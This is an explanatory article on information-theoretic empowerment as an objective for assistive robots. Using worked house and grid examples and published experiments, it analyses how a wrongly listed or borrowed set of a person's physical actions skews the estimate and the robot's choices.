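# Wrong assumptions about what a person can physically do when estimating their empowerment

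## What empowerment measures and what must be assumed about the person

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens to it later. Some designers of assistive robots and software have the assistant estimate a person's empowerment and act to raise it, or at least not lower it, instead of guessing what the person is trying to do. The estimate depends on what the assistant assumes the person can physically do.

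Suppose a house has two rooms downstairs and two upstairs, and boxes block the staircase. A household robot calculates that clearing the stairs would double the number of rooms its owner can reach, so it moves the boxes. But the owner uses a wheelchair and the house has no lift, so the owner can reach only the same rooms as before. The robot's estimate of the owner's empowerment still goes up, because its calculation, though otherwise correct, assumes the owner can climb stairs.

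### From actions to bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* and defined it as "the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel". The channel is the world, with the agent's actions as input and what the agent senses as output. The more reliably the output depends on the choice of action, the more the channel carries. The measure is meant to be very general. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, list money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium as things it treats alike.

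The definition needs a little information theory. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about something before anyone looks. For a quantity X with probabilities p(x) it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x), and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a person who is equally likely to be in any of four rooms has 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another: I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A). If A stands for what a person does and S for where they end up, the mutual information is high when the actions settle the outcome and zero when the actions make no difference. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing among the actions could produce. Put together, the empowerment of an agent in state s is

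E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of actions over T time steps, S_T is the state (or what the agent senses of it) at the end, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. The number of steps, T, is the horizon.

The distribution p(a) is used only to compute empowerment, not to predict what anyone will do. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) give the example of an agent that might prefer to stand near a cliff because it has the option of jumping off, even if it never jumps.

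When every action has exactly one outcome, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the result, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log2 of their number, as Salge, Glackin and Polani show. For example, a person who can reliably get to any of four rooms, including the one they are already in, has log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Extra routes to the same room don't increase this, because only the number of reachable rooms matters.

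In the house with the staircase, the robot's estimate of the owner's empowerment rose from 1 bit (two rooms) to 2 bits (four rooms) after the boxes were moved. The correct figure stayed at 1 bit. The two upstairs rooms are unusable options, meaning outcomes that the estimate counts as reachable but the person cannot bring about.

When actions can fail, counting the reachable outcomes is not enough to calculate empowerment. Suppose the person reaches the room they are heading for 70% of the time, and otherwise ends up in one of the other three with equal probability. All four rooms are still reachable, but empowerment drops from 2 bits to about 0.64. The standard tool for such cases is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a guess at p(a) and repeatedly shifts probability toward the action sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average.

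Klyubin and his co-authors first demonstrated empowerment in a maze, an example that Salge and colleagues revisit. The agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid with walls. At each step it can go north, south, east or west or do nothing, which makes 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. Its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where it can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46. The agent has the same actions available everywhere, but the number of different cells they lead to depends on where it starts.

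### Why an assistant would use it

People's goals are hard to guess, and a wrong guess can be worse than no help. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in a small simulation. A simulated person stands at the centre of a grid, shut in by four blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant can move the blocks but does not know which cell the person wants to reach. Over 100 trials, an assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two candidates got the person there every time if the true goal was on the list, and 55% of the time if it was missing. When the list contained every cell in the grid, success fell to 50%. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block until time ran out, which gave the assistant no further clue.

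An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment did not rely on a list of goals that could be wrong, and it succeeded in all the trials. It was slower, averaging 4.8 steps per successful trip against 2.57 for goal inference with the right short list. The experiment therefore supports using empowerment specifically when the candidate goals are many or wrong. The assistant also had a correct picture of what the person could physically do, because it assumed that the simulated person could step into any free neighbouring cell, which was true.

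Because empowerment ignores a person's goals, maximising it can prevent them from attaining any of those goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a robot decides which parts of the world respond to a person. The person has four possible goals, and a board of seven switches is irrelevant to all of them. If the robot lets the switches respond and blocks the goals, the person can flip any one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot freezes the switches and lets the goals respond, the person can attain whichever goal they hold, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore lets the switches respond and blocks the goals.

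This fault would remain even if the robot knew everything about the person's body. It differs from the staircase problem, where the owner may well want to go upstairs but can't.

### What the assistant has to supply

Klyubin and his co-authors had in mind an agent that evaluates its own situation. Salge and Polani applied the same formula to someone else. They wanted a formal substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being, so they defined human empowerment as the channel capacity from a person's actuators (the parts of the body that act) to that person's sensors. The robot chooses its actions to keep the person's empowerment high.

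Salge and Polani simulated a room in which a laser beam stops a person from passing, but a robot can safely block the beam with its body. They computed the person's empowerment for every position the robot might take up. It is highest when the robot stands in the beam near the right-hand wall, since the person can then walk through. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in their way, and it does not vary with the robot's position when the robot is far off. The robot has an incentive to block the laser only when the person is close enough to the beam to pass it. This incentive comes from the empowerment calculation alone, not from a programmed rule to open passages for people.

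The calculation produces this result, though, because the simulation already specified that the person walks, and how far. Salge and Polani acknowledge this in their caveats. To compute the value, a robot needs a sufficient model of cause and effect, and it must also identify the human, their possible actions, how they perceive the world and what they can do with their actuators. They call this "not a trivial problem". If there were a step behind the laser and the person used a wheelchair, the same calculation, still assuming that the person walks, would send the robot to stand in the beam even though the person could not get past the step.

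The warning covers four inputs, one of which is the action repertoire, the set of actions the person can physically take in a given situation. Because the formula takes a maximum, the result reflects the best possible use of the actions in the set and leaves out any action missing from it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that empowerment over T steps cannot exceed T times log2 of the number of actions. Five actions over five steps would allow up to 11.6 bits, about twice what the best cell of the maze provides.

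Much of that gap comes from the action-effect model, which gives the assumed probability of each later state, given the current state and the actions taken. In the maze, the list of actions includes walking into a wall, but the model predicts that it fails. Similarly, a wheelchair user's list could include "go upstairs", as long as the model predicts that the attempt ends at the foot of the stairs. The number of bits is the same whether the designer omits the action or includes it with no effect. The estimate includes the unusable option only when the action is on the list and the model predicts that it succeeds.

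A drawing by Du and colleagues shows how much this input can implicitly assume about the person's body. A robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening all four gives the person no more than opening B and C. The robot needs a floor plan to recognize that D is redundant and the person's measurements to recognize that A is useless.

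The action-effect model also has to represent uncertainty about outcomes. Salge and Polani point out that this uncertainty lowers empowerment equally whether the world is unpredictable or the model has had too little training. A low estimate of another person's empowerment may therefore mean that the person has few options or that the assistant knows little about them, and the estimate alone does not show which.

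The assistant must also decide which states count as different outcomes. The later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism", so the measure depends on what the agent can sense as well as what it can do. Salge and colleagues show this with a grid that has a box at its centre. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense where it is, its empowerment is the same in every cell. If it can also sense the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, although its actions have exactly the same effects as before. If the box cannot be moved, it only gets in the way, and sensing it does not change the agent's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of outcomes explicit by including in its formula a "sensor" that selects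 which parts of the future state count.

Salge and Polani note that the choice of human sensors largely determines which of a person's capacities a robot protects. In the laser simulation, the person's sensors register only the person's own position, so an assistant using that model would assign value to clearing a path but none to handing over a telephone.

The last input is the horizon, which Salge and Polani call the central free parameter of the calculation. With a horizon of one step, the maze agent's empowerment depends only on the walls next to it. If the horizon is long enough, the agent can reach every cell from every other, and all positions score the same. Setting a horizon in steps also requires assuming how much a person can do in one step, so this input too depends on an assumption about the body.

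An agent estimating its own empowerment can learn much of what its actions do by trying them. Salge and Polani cite controllers that learned the effects of their own actions while balancing a simulated pendulum. Even then, Salge and colleagues observe, the agent computes an approximation that a poor model can skew, while its actual empowerment depends on the world and on its embodiment, meaning the body, senses and equipment that determine what it can do. An assistant estimating a person's empowerment is worse placed because it cannot act with the person's body, and watching the person is not enough. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) points out that estimating another agent's empowerment requires access to that agent's set of actions and to a simulator of the environment.

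The laser room and the grid of heavy blocks avoid the difficulty because the researchers wrote the person's abilities into the simulation themselves. They therefore test the method only with correct assumptions about what the person can do.

### The measures in use

Computing exact capacity takes a lot of computation, since the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, say that other researchers turned to substitutes because capacity is hard to compute. Du and colleagues, for their experiments with human users, replaced capacity with the spread of simulated end states. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure the influence of a person's actions under the person's actual behaviour. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and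 Henriques instead wanted an assistant that could learn from observation alone, so they dropped the person's actions from the calculation and looked at the states the person may reach.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object to capacity for a different reason: it has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals. Their alternative covers a wide range of possible goals and doesn't require guessing which one the person has.

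| Measure | What it is | Does it need a list of the person's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, or empowerment proper (Klyubin and colleagues) | The most information, in bits, that actions can carry into the state at the horizon | Yes, along with their effects |
| Final-state variance (Du and colleagues) | How widely the end states of simulated random actions are spread | Yes, the simulation has to draw its actions from some list |
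| Choice measure (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | The number, or the entropy, of the states a person may reach under their present behaviour | No, observed changes of state are enough |
| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | The information that actions carry into later states under actual behaviour | No full list, but it needs observations of the actions the person takes |
| Goal-based power (Heitzig and Potham) | The capability to attain each of many possible goals, summed over the goals and converted to bits | Yes, along with a model of how the person acts for each goal |

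The measures can disagree about the same person in the same house. Suppose a person ends up in one of the four rooms at random, each equally likely, whatever they do. The entropy of where they end up is 2 bits, so the choice measure scores them as highly as a person who picks a room freely, but the first person's empowerment is zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that, for a person who keeps to their present behaviour, the information the person's actions carry about the end state equals the entropy of the end states minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. This information equals the entropy when the outcome of every action is certain.

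The measures disagree in the opposite direction when a person has fixed habits. Someone who could go to any of the four rooms but always goes to the kitchen has 2 bits of capacity. Their entropy-based choice and effective empowerment are both zero, because these depend on what the person does. An assistant that relied on either of these two measures would not need a list of the person's abilities, but it would also detect no loss if somebody locked the other three doors.

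## What happens when the list of actions is too long or too short

Capacity would reflect the three locked doors only if the assistant had the right list of the person's actions. The list can include actions the person cannot take or omit some that they can.

### Why extra actions never lower the estimate

Capacity is a maximum over all the ways of choosing among the actions. Adding an action to the list can't lower that maximum, because every earlier way of choosing is still available if the new action has probability zero. So if the rest of the model is correct, an impossible action that the model expects to succeed can only make the estimate too high, and a missing action can only make it too low.

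Many extra actions don't change the empowerment estimate. *Capacity-Maximizing Input Symbol Selection for Discrete Memoryless Channels* (Egger, Bitar and colleagues, 2024) studies the same mathematics in communications engineering, where a designer wants to transmit with only some of the available input signals. It proves that the designer can drop an input without reducing the channel's capacity if that input's outcome probabilities are a mixture of those of the remaining inputs. Similarly, if a person can reliably go to the kitchen or the bedroom, an extra action that ends in the kitchen 70% of the time and in the bedroom 30% of the time adds nothing to their empowerment, since they could get the same result by choosing between the two rooms at random with those odds.

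A long list of actions is not a fault in itself, since capacity never requires more inputs than there are outcomes. Egger and colleagues cite this result as well known. The maze agent has 3,125 five-step sequences but can reach at most 46 cells, so 46 well-chosen sequences would give the same empowerment.

There is also an exact test for whether adding an action raises the capacity. Let C be the current capacity, and let Q be the distribution of outcomes when the agent chooses among its current actions with the probabilities that achieve C. The divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P log2(P/Q) measures how far an action's outcome probabilities P differ from Q. Egger and colleagues explain that the divergence equals C for every action in use and is at most C for the rest, so a new action raises the capacity exactly when its divergence exceeds C. In the two-room example, Q is half kitchen and half bedroom,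 and C is 1 bit. The 70/30 action has a divergence of 0.12 bits, so adding it leaves the capacity unchanged. An action that leads to a third room has an infinite divergence, because Q gives that room zero probability, so adding it raises the estimate.

Adding one sequence of actions to the list adds at most one outcome to those the person can choose among. But the designer usually lists single steps, which the assistant combines into sequences, so one extra step can add many sequences. A sixth action in the maze would raise the number of five-step sequences from 3,125 to 7,776. In a house, if the list includes climbing stairs and the person can't climb them, the assistant can wrongly count every room on the floor above as reachable.

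Wrong entries in the list can also combine to cause an error that none of them causes alone. Egger and colleagues observe that capacity does not follow diminishing returns, so an action can add more to a long list than to a short one. Suppose a locked door stands at the foot of the stairs, and the person can neither turn the key nor climb. If only rooms count as outcomes, wrongly assuming that the person can do just one of these things adds nothing, because the other obstacle still keeps them downstairs. Making both assumptions counts every upstairs room as reachable. A designer who tested the assumptions one at a time would find no error in the estimate.

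Some lists are too short only because the full calculation would take too long. In their grid of heavy blocks, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 action sequences and counted the distinct end states. In a world without chance, every state counted this way is reachable, but the sample can miss others, so the estimate may be too low but is never too high. Salge and colleagues describe a more selective method, which keeps the sequences that contribute most to empowerment. It also keeps only one sequence from any group with the same end state, which does not lower the estimate.

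Other measures can go down when the list grows. Final-state variance depends on how often the simulated random actions lead to each place. If half the simulations end at position 0 in a corridor and half at position 10, the variance is 25. If the designer adds an action that ends at position 5 and the simulation draws all three actions equally often, the variance drops to about 17, although the person has gained an option.

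The goal-based measure of Heitzig and Potham can also fall as options are added, because it allows for people choosing wrongly. In their example, a robot decides how many options to offer a person who usually picks the one that serves their goal. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably the person chooses and ζ is how strongly the measure favours reaching goals reliably. With both set to 2, the robot would offer about six options, whereas a robot that maximised capacity would offer as many as it could.

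### The ramp and the stairs

An inflated estimate does no harm if it leads to the same decision as a correct one. In the earlier example, the robot wasted its effort clearing the staircase, but its owner lost nothing because the robot had no better way to help.

Suppose a wheelchair user can reach two rooms, and the robot has time either to clear a ramp to two more or to clear the stairs to six others that only a climber can reach. The robot wrongly assumes that the person can climb.

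| Robot's choice | Estimated rooms | Estimate | Rooms the person can reach | True empowerment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 1 bit | 2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Clear the ramp | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Clear the stairs | 8 | 3 bits | 2 | 1 bit | +2 bits |

The robot clears the stairs, so the person still has 1 bit of empowerment instead of the 2 bits they would have had with the ramp. Two of the three estimates are exactly right, including the one for the person's present situation, so checking that estimate before the robot starts work would not reveal the mistake.

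Salge and colleagues discuss a similar case, a grid with a box at its centre. A box that the agent can sense and push raises the agent's empowerment nearby, while an immovable box lowers it. An assistant that wrongly assumed a person could push a heavy trunk would therefore estimate that leaving it next to them raises their empowerment, when it would actually reduce the number of places they can reach.

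### When an error changes the choice

The condition for a wrong choice takes a few lines of algebra. Write E(x) for the person's true empowerment after the assistant makes choice x, Ê(x) for the estimate, and e(x) = Ê(x) − E(x) for the error. Let u be the better of two choices and v the worse, so that E(u) > E(v). The assistant prefers v when Ê(v) > Ê(u). Substituting E + e for each estimate and rearranging gives

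e(v) − e(u) > E(u) − E(v)

So the robot picks the worse choice exactly when the difference between the errors exceeds the true difference between the choices. In the house, the errors differ by 2 bits and the true values by 1, so the ranking reverses. If the stairs led to only one extra room, the robot would estimate log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, for clearing them. The error would then be 0.58 bits, which is less than the 1-bit gap, so the robot would clear the ramp despite its false belief about the person's legs.

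The same inequality limits how much empowerment the person can lose through the assistant's choice. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, the two errors differ by at most 2ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. When the list is only too long or only too short, the errors can't have opposite signs, and the limit drops to ε. These limits apply to a single decision that depends on empowerment alone. They are also fairly loose, since the largest error in the house example is 2 bits and the loss is 1 bit.

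Two comparisons of different scores give some idea of how stable rankings are, though no experiment described here measures how often a wrong action list reverses a choice. Du and colleagues repeated their grid trials using final-state variance instead of empowerment. For a simulated person trapped in a corner, success fell only from 100% to 99%, but the average successful trip lengthened from 5.24 steps to 8.79. They explain that the less accurate measure occasionally leads the assistant to block the goal.

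Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The average rank correlation between the two scores was 0.75, but the same state ranked highest on both only 58% of the time. The state with the highest goal revelation was still, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Two closely related scores can therefore often have different best options, even though choosing by one sacrifices little of the other. The ramp and the stairs are different because the wrong assumption about climbing greatly affects one option and doesn't affect the others.

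### Errors that affect every choice

Suppose the robot also wrongly assumes that the wheelchair user can stand up, and counts sitting and standing as different outcomes. Every room then counts twice, which adds exactly 1 bit to every estimate. The ramp is still worth 1 bit more than doing nothing, so the error doesn't affect the comparison.

Unusable options distort the comparison between the robot's choices even when every estimate includes the same number of them. Suppose another staircase, already open, leads to eight rooms that the person cannot reach. The robot now estimates log2 10 = 3.32 bits if it does nothing and log2 12 = 3.58 bits if it clears the ramp. Clearing the ramp still ranks higher, but the apparent gain shrinks from 1 bit to 0.26 bits.

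That difference matters when the assistant weighs empowerment against something else. Du and colleagues add the person's weighted empowerment to the assistant's other rewards. Suppose the weight is one unit per bit and clearing the ramp reduces the robot's other rewards by half a unit. The robot should clear the ramp, because the person gains a full bit, but it won't if it estimates the gain at only 0.26 bits.

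A list of actions that is too long can make an assistant overvalue changes to a person's empowerment. For example, the assistant might assume that a person who can use only one hand has two equally capable hands that work independently. If the one hand can produce n distinct outcomes, the assistant counts n × n, and log2 of that is exactly twice the true number of bits. Doubling every estimate preserves their order, but a change that adds 1 bit now appears to add 2. The assistant will therefore accept drawbacks or risks almost twice as large as the change justifies.

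Even a fixed surplus of 1 bit can matter when the assistant adds up its rewards over time, as the one in Du and colleagues' method does, because the surplus counts again at every step. If the task ends when the person reaches their goal, the assistant has slightly more reason to delay that.

### When the list omits something the person can do

Now suppose the person can climb stairs but the robot assumes they cannot. The stairs are clear and the ramp is blocked, so the person can reach eight rooms, two downstairs and six upstairs. The robot then stores boxes on the stairs, blocking them, and the person's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1. The robot's estimate stays at 1 bit throughout, so the robot detects no loss.

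A rule against removing a person's options does not protect options that depend on an action missing from the assistant's list. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews several penalties designed to keep an AI system from disrupting its surroundings. Relative reachability compares how easily the system could reach each state with how easily it could have done so in a baseline case, and penalises only decreases. Attainable utility compares how well the system could do at a range of tasks, and penalises changes in either direction. If a designer adapted either penalty to a person's abilities but left climbing off the list of actions, the penalty for blocking the stairs would be zero, because nothing on the list would have become harder.

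A list of actions that is too short can also cause monitoring to miss a loss of empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines assistants whose help to one person takes options away from a bystander, and it uses negative changes in empowerment to measure the bystander's loss of agency. If the list of the bystander's actions omitted climbing, the measured change would be zero for a bystander who lost the use of the stairs.

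### Increasing empowerment or only preserving it

Salge and Polani propose that a robot should maximise, or at least preserve, human empowerment. The effects of listing too many or too few actions depend on which of these two aims the robot has.

| | Assistant that maximises empowerment | Assistant that only avoids reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| List includes an impossible action | Clears the stairs when the ramp would have helped | Keeps the stairs clear for nobody, and may block the ramp instead |
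| List lacks a possible action | Clears the ramp when the stairs would have helped more | Blocks the stairs and registers no loss |

When an assistant picks the option with the highest estimated empowerment, including an action the person can't do is more misleading than leaving out one they can, because the assistant favours whichever option it has overrated most. If the list is only too short, no estimate is too high, so the person ends up with at least as much empowerment as the assistant expected. For example, a robot that doesn't know its owner can climb stairs clears the ramp instead. The stairs would have given the owner 3 bits of empowerment, but the ramp still raises it from 1 bit to 2.

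That guarantee covers the person's empowerment after the choice, not how much the choice changes it. An estimate of 1 bit after the robot blocks the stairs is correct even though the person has lost 2 bits. A missing action is therefore the more serious error for an assistant whose only job is to preserve the person's empowerment. It can also affect a maximiser that has other rewards, because any benefit from tidier storage outweighs an estimated loss of zero.

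An impossible action in the list can make an assistant that tries to preserve empowerment too cautious, so that it refuses to store boxes on stairs that nobody uses. It can also let the assistant reduce the owner's empowerment. Suppose the owner uses a wheelchair, the ramp is open, and boxes block the stairs. The owner can reach four rooms, or 2 bits, and the robot estimates this correctly. The robot then moves the boxes from the stairs to the ramp. Its estimate rises to eight rooms, or 3 bits, because it wrongly counts climbing the stairs as possible, while the owner's true empowerment falls to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham mention a constraint that the total of their own measure of power must not decrease over time. If the robot applied such a constraint to its estimate here, it could still move the boxes.

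Relative reachability would do better in this case if the designer applied it to the owner's reach. It averages only the decreases in reachability across individual states, so the six imaginary gains upstairs would not cancel the loss of the two rooms beyond the ramp. It would still miss the blocked stairs when the list of actions omits climbing, because the estimated reachability of each upstairs room was already zero.

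Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial protection for an assistant that maximises. They warn that some actions only seem empowering because the model is wrong, and they propose that the robot choose at random, favouring better-scoring actions, instead of always taking the best. In the simplest version, each extra bit of estimated empowerment doubles an action's probability relative to the others. In the example of the ramp and the stairs, if the robot wrongly assumes the owner can climb, it would clear the stairs 57% of the time, clear the ramp 29% of the time and do nothing 14% of the time. The owner would average 1.29 bits, against 1 bit with a robot that always took the highest estimate. When the list of actions is right, however, the same rule gives the owner an average of 1.5 bits, while always clearing the ramp would give 2.

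### When each body can do things the other cannot

The person's true body and the assumed one may each have abilities that the other lacks. For example, a robot might assume that a small child in a house has an adult's body. The child can reach two rooms, and so could an adult, so the robot's estimate of the present situation is correct.

The child can already reach two rooms, and the robot can either clear a corridor or unlock a heavy door. The corridor leads to two more rooms and then, through a low hatch too small for any adult, to another four. The door leads to three rooms, but only an adult could push it open. Clearing the corridor would therefore let the child reach eight rooms, or 3 bits, while unlocking the door would leave the child with two rooms, or 1 bit. The robot assumes the child has an adult's abilities, so it estimates four rooms (2 bits) for the corridor and five (2.32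 bits) for the door. It unlocks the door, which leaves the child with 2 bits less than clearing the corridor would have.

Here the robot underrates the better choice by 1 bit and overrates the worse one by 1.32 bits. The loss is larger than either error because both favor the worse choice. That cannot happen when the list is only too long or only too short.

Overlapping lists also did the most damage in a related experiment. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that try to infer what a person wants from what the person does. Such a robot has to make an assumption about what else the person could have done. If a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one, a robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like paying more.

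The experiment used four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route possible with their own list of actions, and the robot interpreted the demonstration using a different list. Freedman and colleagues then measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the person's actual list. They ran 24 cases for each type of mismatch. The median regret was zero for every type, so the wrong list often made no difference to how well the robot performed.

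The averages differed sharply, however. When the robot's list included all of the person's routes plus a better one that the person lacked, mean regret was 0.228. When the robot's list included that better route but omitted some of the person's routes, mean regret was 2.059. About half of the second figure comes from one extreme case with a regret of 24.7, so the ratio between the averages is unreliable. Only the second kind of mismatch allows the person's best available route to be the worst one on the robot's list, in which case the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

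Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's list large, because that makes the worst mismatch less likely. This suits their problem, where an extra option is only something the robot believes the person turned down, but it does not carry over to capacity, where every extra option can add to the value of a choice and give the assistant a reason to provide that choice. In the house with the ramp, a robot that followed the advice would add climbing the stairs to its list and clear them.

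## Estimates that borrow the assistant's own actions

An assistant plans its own behaviour using a list of the actions it can take and a simulator that predicts their effects. The easiest way to estimate a person's empowerment is to run the same simulator from the person's position, with the same list. The estimate can then include actions that are impossible for the person, even if the assistant never made a wrong guess about the person's body.

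### Why copying is convenient

Assuming that a person can take the same actions as the assistant is sometimes accurate. If both steer one vehicle with the same commands, each command does the same thing whoever gives it. The assumption also lets the designer make the estimate without measuring anybody, before the user has worked with the assistant.

The notation can hide the choice of whose actions the estimate uses. Du and colleagues present *AvE* as the first method, to their knowledge, to assist real users through empowerment. They define the problem with only one set of actions, the assistant's, and treat whatever the person does as part of how the world changes from one moment to the next. The empowerment estimate still needs a list of actions the person can take. Du and colleagues say they get this list by observation when the person and the assistant share a workspace, and directly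 when they share controls.

The copying is easier to see in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Its formal model has separate action sets for the user, the bystander and the assistant, but its procedure for estimating empowerment uses one set for all three. To score a person, the procedure tries each action in that set as the person's first move, has everyone act at random for the remaining steps, and records where the person ends up.

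This procedure gives every action the same probability, so adding actions with no effect can lower the estimate. Such actions would leave capacity unchanged, because computing capacity means searching for the best mix of actions. Suppose a person can step in four directions or stay put, and the estimate looks one step ahead. Five actions with five outcomes give log2 5, or 2.32 bits. If we add three actions that only the assistant can perform and that leave the person where they are, half of the eight actions end in the same cell and the estimate drops to 2 bits, although the person has lost nothing. This follows from the formula, and the experiments did not test for it. A borrowed action can therefore raise an estimate of this kind if the simulator lets the action succeed, or lower it if the simulator doesn't.

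### How AvE estimates a person's control

The algorithm that Du and colleagues use to compute final-state variance has four steps:

1. Start the simulator in the current state.
2. Pick a random action, update the state, and repeat until the horizon.
3. Record the final state, go back to the start, and run the simulation again, N times in all.
4. Return the variance of the recorded final states.

The assistant adds this variance to its other rewards as a bonus, multiplied by a weight called c_emp.

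Du and colleagues use variance instead of counting distinct end states because, in a continuous world, nearly every simulation ends somewhere slightly different, so a count would mean little. They compared variance with empowerment on a simulated pendulum whose empowerment was already known. Both were highest with the pendulum upright and low where it lacked the energy to swing over the top. Using variance this way assumes that random disturbances are small and equally strong everywhere. Otherwise, variation caused by noise would be counted as control.

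Step 2 of the algorithm uses a random action but doesn't specify whose, so the assistant assumes the person can take exactly the actions on the list the designer chooses for that step.

In the drawing with four doors, suppose the robot can fit through door A, which is too small for the person. The robot has time to open only two doors, and it simulates the person with its own body. It will rate opening A and B at log2 3, or 1.58 bits, because the simulated person can stay put or go through either door. It will give B and C the same score. If it chooses A and B, the person gets only 1 bit, because they can either stay put or go through B.

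### If the person could move the blocks

In the grid of heavy blocks, Du and colleagues' estimate let the person walk but not move blocks, so it did not include the assistant's abilities. Empowerment's advantage over goal inference was smaller when the blocks trapped the person in a corner than when they trapped the person in the centre. Goal inference succeeded in every trial when it had a short list of possible goals that included the true one, in 92% when the list left out the true goal, and in 90% when every cell was a possible goal. Empowerment succeeded in every trial, though it took about one step more on average than an assistant that knew the goal from the start.

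The estimate would have been very different if the person's list of actions had included the assistant's own. For example, suppose a person is in the middle of a roomy grid with a block on each of the four sides, and the estimate looks one step ahead, counting the positions of the person and the blocks together, as Du and colleagues did. The person can only stay put, so their true empowerment is zero. But if the simulated person can also move blocks, each block can go to any of the three free cells beside it. That gives 12 possible moves, or 13 outcomes including doing nothing.

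| Position of the northern block | What the person can do | True empowerment | Outcomes with borrowed actions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in place | Stay | 0 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Slid sideways, next to the eastern block | Stay or step north | 1 bit | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Pushed one cell further north | Stay or step north | 1 bit | 15 | 3.91 bits |

Sliding the block sideways gives the person a way out but leaves two blocks in each other's way. The gain and the loss cancel, so the assistant would see no benefit in it. Pushing the block north would appear to add only 0.21 bits, so an assistant with any better use for its time would leave the person shut in. It would also overrate the person's situation before doing anything, because it assumes the trapped person is strong enough to get out.

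### A lander with two pilots

In the other test in *AvE*, the person and the assistant do have the same list of actions. The test uses Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags at a random site, and beginners often crash. The main thruster is either on or off, and the lateral thrusters push left, push right or stay off, which makes six possible commands.

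Du and colleagues gave the player a copilot with the same six commands. The copilot didn't have the flags' locations, but it stored the player's last 20 commands. Following an earlier method, it replaced a command only when it estimated that its own best alternative was better by more than a set margin. For the bonus, it simulated 10 random flights from each state and took the variance of the lander's final positions.

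The first experiments used simulated pilots, each made by impairing a good pilot that landed 58.2% of the time. Each figure below is a pilot's result with its best copilot, averaged over 10 repetitions.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Steers left and right but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
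| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |

The top two rows matter most. A pilot who uses all six commands has at most log2 6, or 2.58, bits per step. A pilot who only pushes left or right has at most 1 bit, and a pilot who never acts has none. As described, the bonus does not adjust the simulated flights to the pilot, so the copilot credited every pilot with all six commands.

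The bonus helped both pilots anyway. The clearest case is the pilot who never acts, whose empowerment is zero whatever the copilot does. If the bonus improved that pilot's landings, it did so by changing how the copilot flew rather than by giving the pilot more control. Du and colleagues expected the bonus to favour a stable lander, and a slow, upright craft helps any pilot. Borrowing the assistant's actions for the estimate may therefore do little harm when the behaviour it rewards suits everyone. The study didn't test this interpretation. It never varied the assumed set of actions, so it can't show whether a correct set would have done better. The gains for these two pilots are also small in absolute terms, and the averages are reported without any measure of variation between repetitions.

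The test with real people gave a clearer result. Twenty players practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, in varying order, without knowing how the two differed. On average, they landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it. Du and colleagues report that the copilot with the bonus slowed the craft down, while the other often let it build up too much speed and crash.

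It is less certain that the players had more control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. With the bonus, they agreed significantly more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that it made the lander more stable but took away some of their control over the left and right thrusters.

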